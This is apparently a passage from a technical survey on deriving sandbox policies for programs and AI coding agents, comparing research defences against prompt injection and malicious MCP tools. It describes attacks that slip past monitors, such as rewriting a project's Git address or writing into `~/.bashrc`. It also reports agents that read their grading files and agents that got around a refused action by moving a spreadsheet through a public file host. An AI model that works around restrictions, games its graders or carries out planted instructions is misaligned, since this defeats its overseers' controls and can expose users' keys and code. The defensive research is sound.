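A reviewer of a derived policy can supply information that the tool didn't have. The operator of `nightcopy` may know that the company doesn't back up keys and that restores have to work. Before opening the log, it helps to write down what the program should do, in a few lines such as "reads the documents, sends them to our account, writes them back on request". The operator can then look for events that don't fit the description and for parts of the description that have no events. Without the description, the missing restore is easy to overlook because nothing in the log points to it.

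The operator should also look at the individual events before accepting any wildcards. A line that shows `nightcopy` reading the SSH key `id_ed25519` is alarming, but the link led to Lena's entire home directory, so the log may contain entries for hundreds of her other files. Once the operator replaces all these entries with `/home/lena/**`, the profile no longer shows that `nightcopy` read the key.

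Reviewers can add only what they know. An operator who finds Lena's files in the log can't tell whether she wanted them backed up and has to ask her. Reviewers with the right knowledge still miss things, as the seven developers with the watchdog program did. Care doesn't help when a wanted and an unwanted operation look the same in the log.

A reviewer can at least record the reasons for each decision in the profile, so that the next person doesn't have to guess which rules came from the recording:

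```
  /srv/docs/**                 r,
  # Restores need this. Not in the recording; test it regularly.
  /srv/docs/**                 w,
  # A stray link led to a key. Keys don't belong in the backup.
  audit deny /home/*/.ssh/**   r,
```

The word `audit` keeps refused attempts in the log. The write permission also applies during the nightly backup, so a hijacked `nightcopy` could overwrite the documents. A separate profile for restores would prevent that. The operator needs a check outside AppArmor to keep the documents out of a stranger's account at the same storage provider. For example, a relay could handle the encrypted connection itself and accept only the company's account.

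## What goes wrong when the workload is an AI agent

Unlike `nightcopy`, whose purpose fits into one line, an AI agent has no fixed purpose. It is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, often including a shell in which it runs commands and code. It may repair a test one day and turn a spreadsheet into a report the next. A policy derived from code or recorded runs reflects only code that already exists, but an agent writes new code for each task.

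### Analysing an interpreter

An agent's program file reveals little about what the agent will do. Claude Code, for example, runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript. Claude Code also starts a shell, which starts Python, compilers and anything else the task requires. The model's commands arrive over the network as text, and the interpreters read the agent's scripts as data. A filter derived from these program files would, like Confine's filter for a Perl container, allow every system call the interpreters might make for any script.

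DeMarinis and colleagues exclude interpreters and other software that starts arbitrary programs from sysfilter's scope. Sysfilter can merge the filters for several programs, but this requires a list of those programs, and an agent can install or write one that nobody expected.

BEACON, which records containers instead of analysing code, also leaves out interpreters. Kang and colleagues assume that it isn't feasible to reduce the attack surface of container images that hold only an operating system, such as Ubuntu, or a language, such as Python. They argue that people normally build a specific application on top of such an image, which BEACON can then record. An agent with a shell may use the operating system and language directly, so there is no specific application to record.

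Web applications written in PHP are an easier case, because their scripts exist before anyone derives a policy. An earlier system, Saphire, works out which system calls each built-in PHP function can make. It then lists the built-in functions in each script and gives the script a filter that allows their calls. Maquelin (2022), in *System Call Argument Filtering for Interpreted Languages*, tried to add limits on the calls' arguments and tested two methods on phpMyAdmin, Drupal and Joomla. Recording the interpreter's runs produced restrictions for about 40% of the arguments. Symbolic execution produced them for less than 10%, and the resulting policies interfered with the applications' normal work. The path through an interpreter depends heavily on the script it receives. Symbolic execution has only a placeholder for that script, so there can be more paths than it can follow.

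A filter derived from each of the agent's scripts just before the script runs would allow whatever the script does. If a hostile web page had led the agent to write a script that uploads a private key, the filter would include `openat`, `socket` and `connect`, because the script needs them. The same happens with a function planted in an update, because code analysis allows the system calls it finds in the code, including those made by malicious code.

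Static analysis of an agent's behaviour won't produce a useful policy, because a model's output can be any program and the analysis therefore has to include every system call. For an agent with a shell, the reachable set contains from the start everything that the policy and the user's account permit, whereas for `thumbd` this was true only after an intruder had taken it over. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also calls such analysis "fundamentally infeasible", but because a model's output varies. Variation is not quite the reason, since an over-approximation can cover unpredictable choices.

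### Repeating the same task

A recording at least gives a finite list of system calls, but its value depends on how closely the agent's next run resembles the recorded ones. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues measured this resemblance in *AgentSpy* (2026). They ran the agent program Codex on 77 tasks, three times per task with each of three models. Their tool recorded the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it started.

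The researchers compared the commands, files and network hosts in each set of runs. Their similarity score is 1 if two runs use the same resources in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. With the model GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average. When one or two of the three runs came from a very different task, the average was 0.30. A mixed set still contains one pair of runs of the same task, so if that pair scores about 0.60, two runs of different tasks score about 0.15.

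A single connection to a new host barely changes the score, but an exact policy would refuse it because the policy allows only resources that appeared in the recorded runs. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. All three runs with the model GLM-5.3 Flash passed all nine tests. In the first two, the agent ran Python and queried databases such as Crossref. In the third, it also ran `curl`, `head` and a search script supplied with the task, and it contacted DBLP, DuckDuckGo and Bing. An exact policy built from the first two runs would have refused those three programs and the connections to those three services.

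In the paper's selected list for this task, seven entries appeared in only one of the three runs. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore at least 7/3 new entries in the next run. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but this recording is clearly far from complete.

Other measurements also show that an agent's behavior varies between runs. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran one software task three times and got three entirely different solutions, which changed different numbers of files. Behavior also varies between models. On the same set of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 handed some of the work to sub-agents and searched the web, while GLM-4.7-Flash did almost everything in the local shell. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which measures of an agent's activity varied substantially between runs of the same task, even when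 the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was fixed.

A successful run can also contain actions the operator didn't want. Bühler and colleagues found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations of a task and a model in which all three runs passed the tests. The share was 2 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 3 of 21 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 11 of 27 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, though this isn't a strict comparison because each model passed a different set of tasks. In six cases, all with DeepSeek, the agent read the files used to grade its work. A policy that permitted everything in these recordings would also permit the unwanted activity.

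Some of these judgements are debatable. For example, Bühler and colleagues count the DuckDuckGo search in the bibliography task as unrelated because the task didn't ask for it, but searching the web for a title is a sensible way to check whether a publication exists.

### A test repair and an upgrade

To see what happens when the task changes, suppose that Omar, a developer, uses a coding agent called `fixbot` on a Python project in `/work/shop`. He records the agent in AppArmor's complain mode while it fixes a failing test. `fixbot` searches the code, edits `cart.py`, runs the tests and contacts its model provider.

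Omar then allows exactly the actions in the log. The profile lets `fixbot` start `bash`, `grep`, `sed`, `git` and `python3`, which all run under the same profile. `fixbot` can also read the project's files, write to `cart.py` and a few temporary files, and connect to the model provider's address.

The next day, Omar asks `fixbot` to upgrade a library that reads XML files. The installer, `pip`, has to download the new version as source code and compile it. The profile refuses step after step, and each time Omar adds a rule:

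| Step | Why the exact profile refuses it | Rule that makes it work | What else the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start `pip` | The test repair didn't use it | `/work/shop/.venv/bin/* ix` | Starting any program placed in that directory |
| Download the library | The profile lists only the model provider's address | `network inet tcp` | Sending the source code to any server |
| Unpack it | The temporary files have new names | `/tmp/** rw` | Changing other programs' temporary files |
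| Compile it | No compiler ran in the recording | `/usr/bin/* ix` | Starting `ssh`, `curl` and most other installed programs |
| Install it and update the list of dependencies | Of the project's files, only `cart.py` was writable | `/work/shop/** rw` | Deleting the tests or changing the project's Git settings |

Omar opens the network to all addresses because the package index runs on shared servers whose addresses change. The upgrade now succeeds, but the rules are more dangerous together than separately because they let `fixbot` download any program into the project and run it. The library's build script, written by strangers, runs with the same permissions.

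Some damage can also outlast the session. A process under this profile could change the address Git sends the project to, so that Omar's next upload goes to a stranger. Bühler and colleagues tested this attack, and their monitoring rules missed it every time because the change stayed inside the project directory. A process could also leave a script in `.git/hooks`. Git would run it when Omar next saved a change from his own terminal, where the profile doesn't apply.

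The exact profile was also weaker than it looked, because it blocked `curl` but allowed `python3`, which can download files just as well. Once a profile allows an interpreter, its list of other permitted programs restricts very little. The remaining protection comes from the rules for files and network addresses, which Omar had to widen.

A seccomp filter recorded during the test repair would probably have needed fewer changes, because both tasks open files, start programs and connect to servers, and so use mostly the same system calls. But a filter that couldn't distinguish the tasks would also have let `fixbot` send the source code anywhere from the first day.

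Omar could have recorded an upgrade before enforcing anything, but that would have given him the broad profile from the start. The next task might require a database or an older version of Python, and a single profile has to allow everything that any task needs. A separate profile for each task would be tighter, but recording is worthwhile when the same work repeats, as it does for `thumbd`. Omar upgrades this library only once, and the upgrade is finished by the time he has recorded it.

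### ARMO's four choices

*Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents* (Ben Naim, 2026) divides the step from recording to policy into four choices. Ben Naim is a product executive at ARMO, which sells software for generating such policies, and the article offers no data. The article is useful mainly because it names decisions that a tool may otherwise make by default.

The operator first chooses where to enforce the policy: network access and identity, system calls, or the application layer, where a policy can check the agent's tool calls and their parameters. Ben Naim considers the application layer best for most agents but recommends combining all three. Ben Naim also warns that agents generate code with varying sequences of system calls, so a tight profile "from week one breaks on week three". But a seccomp filter ignores the order of calls, so a new sequence causes a failure only if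 it includes a call the filter doesn't allow.

When the agent has a shell, the application layer can miss what its commands do. In an example from Bühler and colleagues, the agent's log contains a single command that ran a script and ended successfully. The system-call log shows that the script also opened a private SSH key and connected to an outside server.

Generalisation, which Ben Naim calls closure, is the second choice. Suppose an agent reads from a storage area named `research-corpus-v2`. A literal policy allows only that area and fails when someone renames it. A structural policy allows reading from any area whose name starts with `research-corpus`, but still no writing. A probabilistic policy also uses how often each action normally occurs and sends unusual cases to a reviewer. Ben Naim recommends structural policies that state what may vary. Such a policy would handle `research-corpus-v3`,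 but it wouldn't have helped Omar much, because his second task needed different programs, servers and directories. A rule broad enough to allow them would also have allowed most of the harmful acts in the table.

The operator also has to decide what to do with rare events. For a stable agent observed for 14 days, Ben Naim suggests allowing only behaviour that occurred more than five times in more than three sessions, and having a reviewer look at the rest. This threshold would exclude behaviour seen only during a single attack or a single upgrade. It would still allow an agent to read its own grading tests if it had done so habitually.

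The last choice is when the policy expires. According to Ben Naim, an operator should derive it again after a change to the model, the agent's standing instructions, its tools or its access rights. Both measurement studies found differences between models, which supports at least deriving the policy again when the model changes. But Omar changed none of these when he gave `fixbot` a new task. Ben Naim acknowledges that an agent that generates code may not settle into a stable pattern within 30 days, compared with seven days for an agent with fixed instructions and few tools.

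### How agents react to refusals

When the kernel refuses a call, an ordinary program does whatever its developers wrote for that case, but an agent passes the error message to its model, whose output determines what the agent tries next. A recording made in complain mode can't capture that reaction because almost nothing fails in that mode.

An agent may respond to a restriction by working around it, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among the unintended behaviours observed in Claude. Even an accidental restriction can lead to harm. Bühler and colleagues describe a case disclosed by OpenAI in which several agents were building a spreadsheet and had instructions to use only local files. A fault stopped them from reading each other's files, so they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A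 policy that wrongly denies a system call could have the same effect.

*MetaPermit* (2026) measured how an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 reacted to refused tool calls in 70 test cases. The researchers chose these cases, which all involved attacks, because they triggered refusals. When the agent was told only that its call had been denied, it made an average of 4.33 further tool calls. In 70% of the cases with a refusal, the policy refused at least two calls. The agent still completed the user's task in about a third of them. It recovered better when the message explained which condition had failed.

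Operators can influence these reactions. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system with four ways of handling a refusal, and the operator sets which one applies in the agent's standing instructions. In one, the agent asks the user for the missing permission, and in another it keeps retrying until the system has automatically set the right permissions. A recording made under one setting may be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour under another.

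This makes the log of an enforced policy hard to interpret. If the profile blocks `pip`, `fixbot` might try to download the library with Python, copy an old version from another project, or rewrite the code to work without the library. The log would then contain refusals for each failed attempt. If Omar ran `aa-logprof` on it and accepted every suggestion, he would permit all the workarounds as well as the one operation the task required.

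The kernel makes the problem worse by returning only an error code, which doesn't identify the policy as the cause. The tool that runs the agent's commands could add an explanation and tell the agent to ask before trying anything else. The *MetaPermit* result suggests this would help, though it was obtained with one model and involved tool calls, not system calls.

### Separating the stable parts from the shell

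Some parts of an agent behave like ordinary programs. Whatever the task, the agent program reads its settings, saves the conversation, contacts the model provider and starts tools. An MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, may have one purpose, such as looking up entries in a bug tracker. An operator can derive policies for these parts much as for `thumbd`, and derive them again after updates. An MCP server that accepts Python code is different, because its input can be any program.

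Zheng and colleagues found a similar division in memory use. Across 144 tasks, the agent program used a steady amount of about 185 megabytes. Processes started by tool calls caused almost all the fluctuations, with peaks typically between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. The stable and the variable work therefore happen largely in separate processes, and Linux can apply a different policy to each. Memory use doesn't show which permissions a process needs, however.

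It is harder to give the shell its own policy if the agent program starts it directly. The shell inherits the agent program's seccomp filter, so that filter must allow every call that any command might need. AppArmor can normally move the shell to a broader profile, but not once the agent program has set `no_new_privs` to install its filter. A separate service that starts the shell on request avoids both problems.

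The shell still needs a policy, and neither method of derivation can supply a good one, so someone has to decide what the agent may access. Lu and colleagues propose declaring such rules in ClawLess. When the agent downloads or generates a script, ClawLess runs it in a sandbox with no more permissions than the agent has. The agent can refer to a password or key without being able to read it. Another rule forbids the agent to send data out after it has read a sensitive file. Taken literally, this rule would also cut the agent off from an outside model provider. A practical version would need an exception, and the file's contents could still reach the provider.

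Bühler and colleagues tested a simpler set of handwritten rules that forbid reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, contacting unlisted servers, gaining privileges and running programs from untrusted locations. The rules raised no alerts in 25 harmless runs. In another 25 runs, the agent received malicious instructions and carried them out 18 times. The rules detected 14 of these and missed the four that changed the Git address. This suggests that a few prohibitions can work across tasks better than a recorded list of permissions, although the test covered only five tasks. The rules only raised alerts, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have reacted to being blocked.

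For `fixbot`, Omar could give the shell a disposable copy of the project without any of his keys. A relay could restrict downloads to the package index. When `fixbot` has finished, he could review the changed source files and copy only those back, leaving the Git settings and hooks behind. With these limits, the shell could run almost any program inside the copy, and Omar wouldn't need to predict which ones the next task requires.

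## Policies derived for AI agents and their tools, and how well they worked

Omar had to choose the limits for `fixbot` himself. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 generate such limits automatically. They differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a tool's source code, records of earlier runs, or the task the user typed in. Most use a language model to write or apply the policy.

### From a tool's source code

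An MCP server usually runs with all the permissions of the user who started it, even if it only looks up the weather. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, set out to give each server a list of the permissions it needs. The list, called a manifest, uses 18 fixed capabilities, such as reading files, making outgoing connections and starting other programs. AgentBound generates it in two steps:

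1. The model GPT-5 mini reads the server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest with a reason for each capability. It does this five times, because the drafts vary.
2. The larger model GPT-5 compares the five drafts with the code and merges them into one.

AgentBound rejects draft policies that contain an unknown capability or lack a reason. But the models don't trace calls through the program as sysfilter does, so they may miss something the code needs.

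The team generated manifests for 296 popular servers. About 83% of the manifests allowed outgoing network access, 80% allowed reading environment variables (which often hold passwords for online services), and 74% allowed reading files. A manifest typically lists permission to read files without specifying which ones. When the server starts, the user chooses the directories and network addresses, and AgentBound runs the server in a container limited to those. Much of the protection therefore depends on the user's choices.

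To check the manifests, the team sent 96 to the servers' developers and got no reply about 71. Developers accepted 17 unchanged and rejected four, and four were still under discussion. The paper reports that 80.9% were correct, which matches 17 of the 21 that developers accepted or rejected. One developer objected that a server had permission to read files when it only contacted online services. Another wanted access to particular environment variables instead of all of them, a restriction AgentBound can apply when the server starts.

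The paper reports 100% recall because no developer reported a missing capability, but a comparison with handwritten manifests casts doubt on that figure. Two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 of the 96 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs exactly for 28 servers and differed in a total of 29 capabilities for the other 20. In 23 of those 29 cases, the generator left out a capability that the handwritten manifest included, which would cause a false denial if the handwritten manifest was right. Developers who skim a plausible list may notice an odd entry more easily than a missing one. The paper also reports 96.4% accuracy for this comparison, but that figure counts every capability on every server, including easy decisions such as not giving a weather service access to Bluetooth.

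AgentBound stopped an altered Google Maps server from sending requests to a stranger's address. It couldn't stop a time server whose description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, because the transfers went through another server that was allowed to make them. The manifests for these altered servers came from the original, harmless versions, so the test doesn't show what the generator would permit if it were run on malicious code.

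Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, go further and infer which directories a tool should reach. Their system, MCP-FSD, looks for MCP tools that can read files they have no business reading. Let Reach(*t*) be the file operations that an attacker can make tool *t* perform by choosing its arguments, and let *B*(*t*) be those that its description and setup justify. The tool is vulnerable if Reach(*t*) ⊄ *B*(*t*), so the definition compares reachable with intended behaviour. MCP-FSD can't simply take *B* from the code, because the code contains the flaw. Instead, it estimates *B* as follows:

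1. It collects the directories named in the server's launch settings and the arguments through which the tool receives paths.
2. A language model drafts a policy from these and the tool's description.
3. MCP-FSD searches the source code for other paths the tool needs, such as those of its libraries, and adds any that the draft lacks.
4. It runs a harmless call under the policy to check that the tool still works.

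The inferred policy for `git_add`, a tool in Anthropic's Git server, allowed reading and writing in the project directory and reading the libraries. The tool itself accepted paths outside the project, so an attacker could have it add a private key and then display the key with a second tool. The policy blocked this attack. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

MCP-FSD confirmed 150 vulnerable cases. It counted a case only if the attack worked without the policy and failed with it, and the harmless call still worked with the policy in place. Because of this selection, the count doesn't show how often the policies succeed. Huang and colleagues say they didn't measure how accurate the inferred boundaries were. The harmless call amounts to a very short training run, and a policy that allows it may still block the tool's next legitimate use. That matters less if a person then reviews the reported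 flaw than if the policy is put straight into use.

### From past runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) learns limits from an agent's earlier runs. It records tool calls instead of system calls and covers only agents with a specific job, such as handling email. These agents should behave more regularly than `fixbot`.

Agent-Sentry is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email, file or web page and the model follows it as if the user had written it. For each tool call, it records the tool, its arguments, its result and the source of each argument. It can therefore distinguish an account number that the user typed from one that came out of an incoming email. When the agent proposes an action, Agent-Sentry decides in up to three steps:

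1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the tools used before it and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if it is 0.66 or more.
2. For calls in between, it looks up sensitive arguments, such as recipients, in a list of values from harmless runs. It allows the call if they are on the list and come from trusted sources.
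3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

The classifier handled 96.1% of decisions, and 3.1% went to the language model. The classifier's training data has to include successful attacks labelled as such, which an AppArmor recording does not need.

The researchers built a collection of 5,380 recorded runs, trained the classifier on part of it and tested it on the rest. Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of the attacks. On tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two existing benchmarks for agents, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks but allowed only 64.4% of the harmless runs.

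The drop came partly from how the requests were phrased. In the training runs, users generally named important details such as the recipient's account. In a typical AgentDojo request, the user only asks the agent to read `payments.txt` and pay the bill, so the account number comes from an untrusted file, as it would in an attack. More than a third of the harmless runs failed, even though the agents and tools were the same.

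A version with handwritten detectors in place of the trained classifier allowed 79.1% of the harmless runs. Its first step allows any call that matches none of its rules, so some unfamiliar behaviour gets through without further checks. After learning from the same runs it was tested on, this version produced the paper's best-known results for the two benchmarks, allowing 95.1% of harmless runs and blocking 94.3% of attacks. On runs it hadn't seen, it allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

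The language model did about as well without the other two steps. With a carefully tuned prompt, it allowed 98.0% of the harmless runs in the researchers' own collection and blocked 95.4% of the attacks. The learned limits therefore added little accuracy there, although they cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07. They also make the results depend less on a good prompt. With an untuned prompt, the model alone allowed 82.0% of the harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of the attacks.

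Agent-Sentry can miss a forged invoice that looks real but contains the attacker's account number. It also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from. It checks these reports against the source texts, but an attacker might still cause a false report that passes this check. All the tests replayed recorded runs, so they don't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

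### From a few preset rules and judgement at run time

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) handles file access, program starts and similar requests with a seccomp feature that pauses a system call and hands it to a separate process for a decision. This process can identify the file the call refers to. AgentBouncer sends network traffic through a proxy that can read the address and content of web requests.

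The system starts with 60 preset allow rules, which permit actions such as running the programs in `/bin` or reading shared libraries. Joos and Pradel based them on the usual layout of a Unix system, their assumptions about what is trustworthy, and system calls observed while a coding agent was running.

If neither a rule nor an earlier decision covers a request, a language model called the arbiter decides whether to allow it. The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request. It refuses anything unsafe. The less clearly the task requires an operation, the more certain the arbiter has to be that the operation is safe. For example, an agent whose task is to change the terminal's search path may add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The arbiter refuses the same change if the task is to update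 a README file.

An average task produced 28,167 requests. The preset rules covered 96.7% of them and earlier decisions covered another 3.3%, leaving about eight for the arbiter.

The main test used 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or sending private data to a stranger. The researchers delivered each goal in four ways: through an instruction in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script and a tampered project. During each of the resulting 340 attacks, the agent was also repairing a real bug from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. The table compares AgentBouncer with other defences. The table's last two columns come from 85 tasks without an attack.

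| Defence | How it decides | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift | Models compare tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard, prompt only | A model checks the task once | 84.1% | 75.3% | – |
| Llama Guard, each tool call | A model checks every tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
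| AgentSentinel | A model reviews events and kills the process | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | Preset rules and an arbiter for system calls | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

With only 85 tasks, differences of a few percentage points in the share solved may be due to chance. The differences in successful attacks are much larger. In one case, a malicious tool checked the agent's patch as advertised but also deleted a system file containing group passwords. Nothing in the tool call looked suspicious, so AgentSpec and Drift allowed it. AgentSentinel detected the deletion after it had happened. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the tool finish its check.

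AgentBouncer refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls still worked. In the runs with attacks, about four-fifths of the mistaken refusals were for `/etc/passwd`, which `ls` reads to display user names. Without access to the file, `ls` prints numbers instead. AgentBouncer's supervision added 47 seconds and $0.0036 in model costs to a task that otherwise took about a minute. AgentSentinel added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much in model costs.

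The team also ran AgentBouncer without the arbiter, refusing every request the preset rules didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks. Joos and Pradel cite this result to illustrate why a fixed policy can't work for open-ended tasks. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the preset rules don't let the agent change project files, which repairing a bug requires. The arbiter is instructed to allow access to the project directory, so a fixed policy with the same permission would have made a fairer comparison.

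Of the 340 attacks, 36 succeeded against the full system. Most of these involved operations that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code into `~/.bashrc` worked, because the arbiter receives the name of the file but not the text the agent writes. Attacks that added text to the task description succeeded in 14.1% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the others. The arbiter also receives that description, so the added text can mislead both the arbiter and the agent.

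The arbiter can also extend a permission to an entire directory, as an operator does by pressing G in `aa-logprof`, and either can make the rule too broad. In one run, the arbiter let `grep` read a file about the processor and extended the permission to everything under `/sys` without a person's approval. A malicious tool later read a harmless kernel setting there without another check.

### From the stated task

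*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which uses a language model to write a new policy from each user request. For every command the agent could use, the policy specifies whether the agent may run it, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary code then checks each command against the policy, so nothing the agent reads later can change the outcome of a check.

The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tools' documentation and information the developer trusts, such as file names and the user's list of email addresses. It isn't given incoming emails, which might contain planted instructions.

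In the paper's example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only to addresses at `work.com` with "urgent" in the subject line. This policy is sensible but has two flaws. If a colleague reports an emergency under the subject "Server down", the policy blocks a reply with the same subject. The recipient rule also matches any address containing `@work.com`, so it would accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, even though the policy's explanation limits recipients to Alice's work contacts. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that such explanations match the rules, and a developer can also ask the user to approve the policy first.

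With Conseca, an agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 file and email tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy and 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. The tests also included a planted email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent sometimes obeyed when it shouldn't have. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is promising, but it comes from only one planted message.

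If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, a policy writer that can't see emails can't know which actions that will take. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by updating the policy as the agent learns more. A language model proposes each update, and a solver for logical formulas checks whether the new policy *P*′ allows only calls that the old policy *P* allowed (*P*′ ⊆ *P*). If so, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it, or the operator can set a standing answer. Without approval, permissions can only shrink, as under seccomp.

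Their example starts with a request to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically limits posting to that name.
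4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this misleads the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Only 6% of the policy updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

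Sequeira and colleagues got a less favourable result for Progent, which blocked 97.7% of attacks in their own collection of runs but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. However, they used one policy per agent instead of a new one for each task. Their example is a good argument for deriving policies from the task. The same email address is the right recipient in some tasks and the attacker's choice in others, so any single list of permitted recipients will be wrong for some tasks.

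### How much of the intention a task supplies

A request contains information that a recording lacks. The two companies that run `nightcopy` would produce identical recordings, but one of them can write "leave out private keys", and a policy generator can use that instruction. A policy for a single task can also expire when the task ends, so Omar's permissions for the library upgrade would no longer apply when `fixbot` started another task.

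But people rarely spell out every limit. "Upgrade the XML library" leaves open whether the library's build script may use the network, or whether `fixbot` may change a test that fails afterwards. The model has to guess, and the system then strictly enforces its guess. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the generator's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the steps the task requires. Deriving the policy from the task therefore narrows the gap between behaviour and intention, but the remaining gap depends on how well the model interprets the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca implicitly assumes a safe policy generator, and adds that a hijacked agent could combine several permitted actions into a harmful plan.

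Progent leaves the most difficult decisions to the approver. In the example, the legitimate need for Slack and the attacker's need to send email both arise from emails, and the solver treats both as expansions. A user who approves updates can judge them against what they intended. An operator who automatically approves every update gives up the protection, and refusing every update would make this task impossible.

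Another limit is that a rule can depend only on what it can check. Progent's rule fixes the Slack message's recipient but doesn't restrict its text, so a planted instruction could still falsify the summary. An agent with a shell also needs limits on files and network access, because rules for tool calls don't control what a script does.

### Declaring the rules by hand

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) is mainly about enforcing a policy that the developer writes by hand. The policy lists which directories a program may read and write and which servers it may contact. Sandlock enforces most fixed rules through seccomp and Landlock, a Linux mechanism that lets a process without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and the network.

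Wang and Zheng agree that fixed rules alone suit agents poorly. Installing a package requires the network, but running the tests afterwards may not. The developer can therefore supply a function that Sandlock calls when certain events occur, such as one that withdraws network access when the test program starts. The developer can also divide a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads private data has no network access. Sandlock can hold back file changes until the user accepts them, so Omar would not need to make a disposable copy of his project.

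In ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or contacting an unlisted server, Sandlock did what the policy required. It added only about five milliseconds to a program's startup time. The checks can't show whether a developer will choose good rules, and Wang and Zheng explicitly leave it to the developer to divide a task into stages sensibly. For example, if Omar withdrew network access when the tests began, the library's build script would already have run with network access during installation. To prevent this, he would have to know when the script runs and put the download and the build into separate stages.

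The error figures below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Source of the policy | Layer | Who or what checks the policy | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | A tool's code and documentation | Files, network and other resources of an MCP server | The server's developer, if they reply; the user chooses directories and addresses | 20 of 48 manifests differed from handwritten ones |
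| MCP-FSD | A tool's description, launch settings and code | File access by an MCP tool | A harmless test call | Accuracy of the policies not measured |
| Agent-Sentry (trained classifier) | Earlier runs, with and without attacks | Tool calls | No person; a model judges unclear calls | Own collection: 3.6% of harmless runs blocked, 3.2% of attacks missed; other benchmarks: 35.6% and 9.1% |
| AgentBouncer | 60 preset rules and a model's decisions during the run | System calls and web requests | The operator can adjust the preset rules; nobody checks the model's decisions before they apply | 10.6% of attacks succeeded; 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed |
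| Conseca | The request and trusted context | Tool calls | Optionally the user or an expert | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, compared with 14.0 without a policy |
| Progent | The request, then results from tools | Tool calls | A solver detects new permissions; an approver accepts or refuses them | 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, 3.9% on ASB |
| Sandlock | A developer's declaration | System calls, files, network and web requests | The developer | None in ten enforcement checks; errors in the declared policies not measured |
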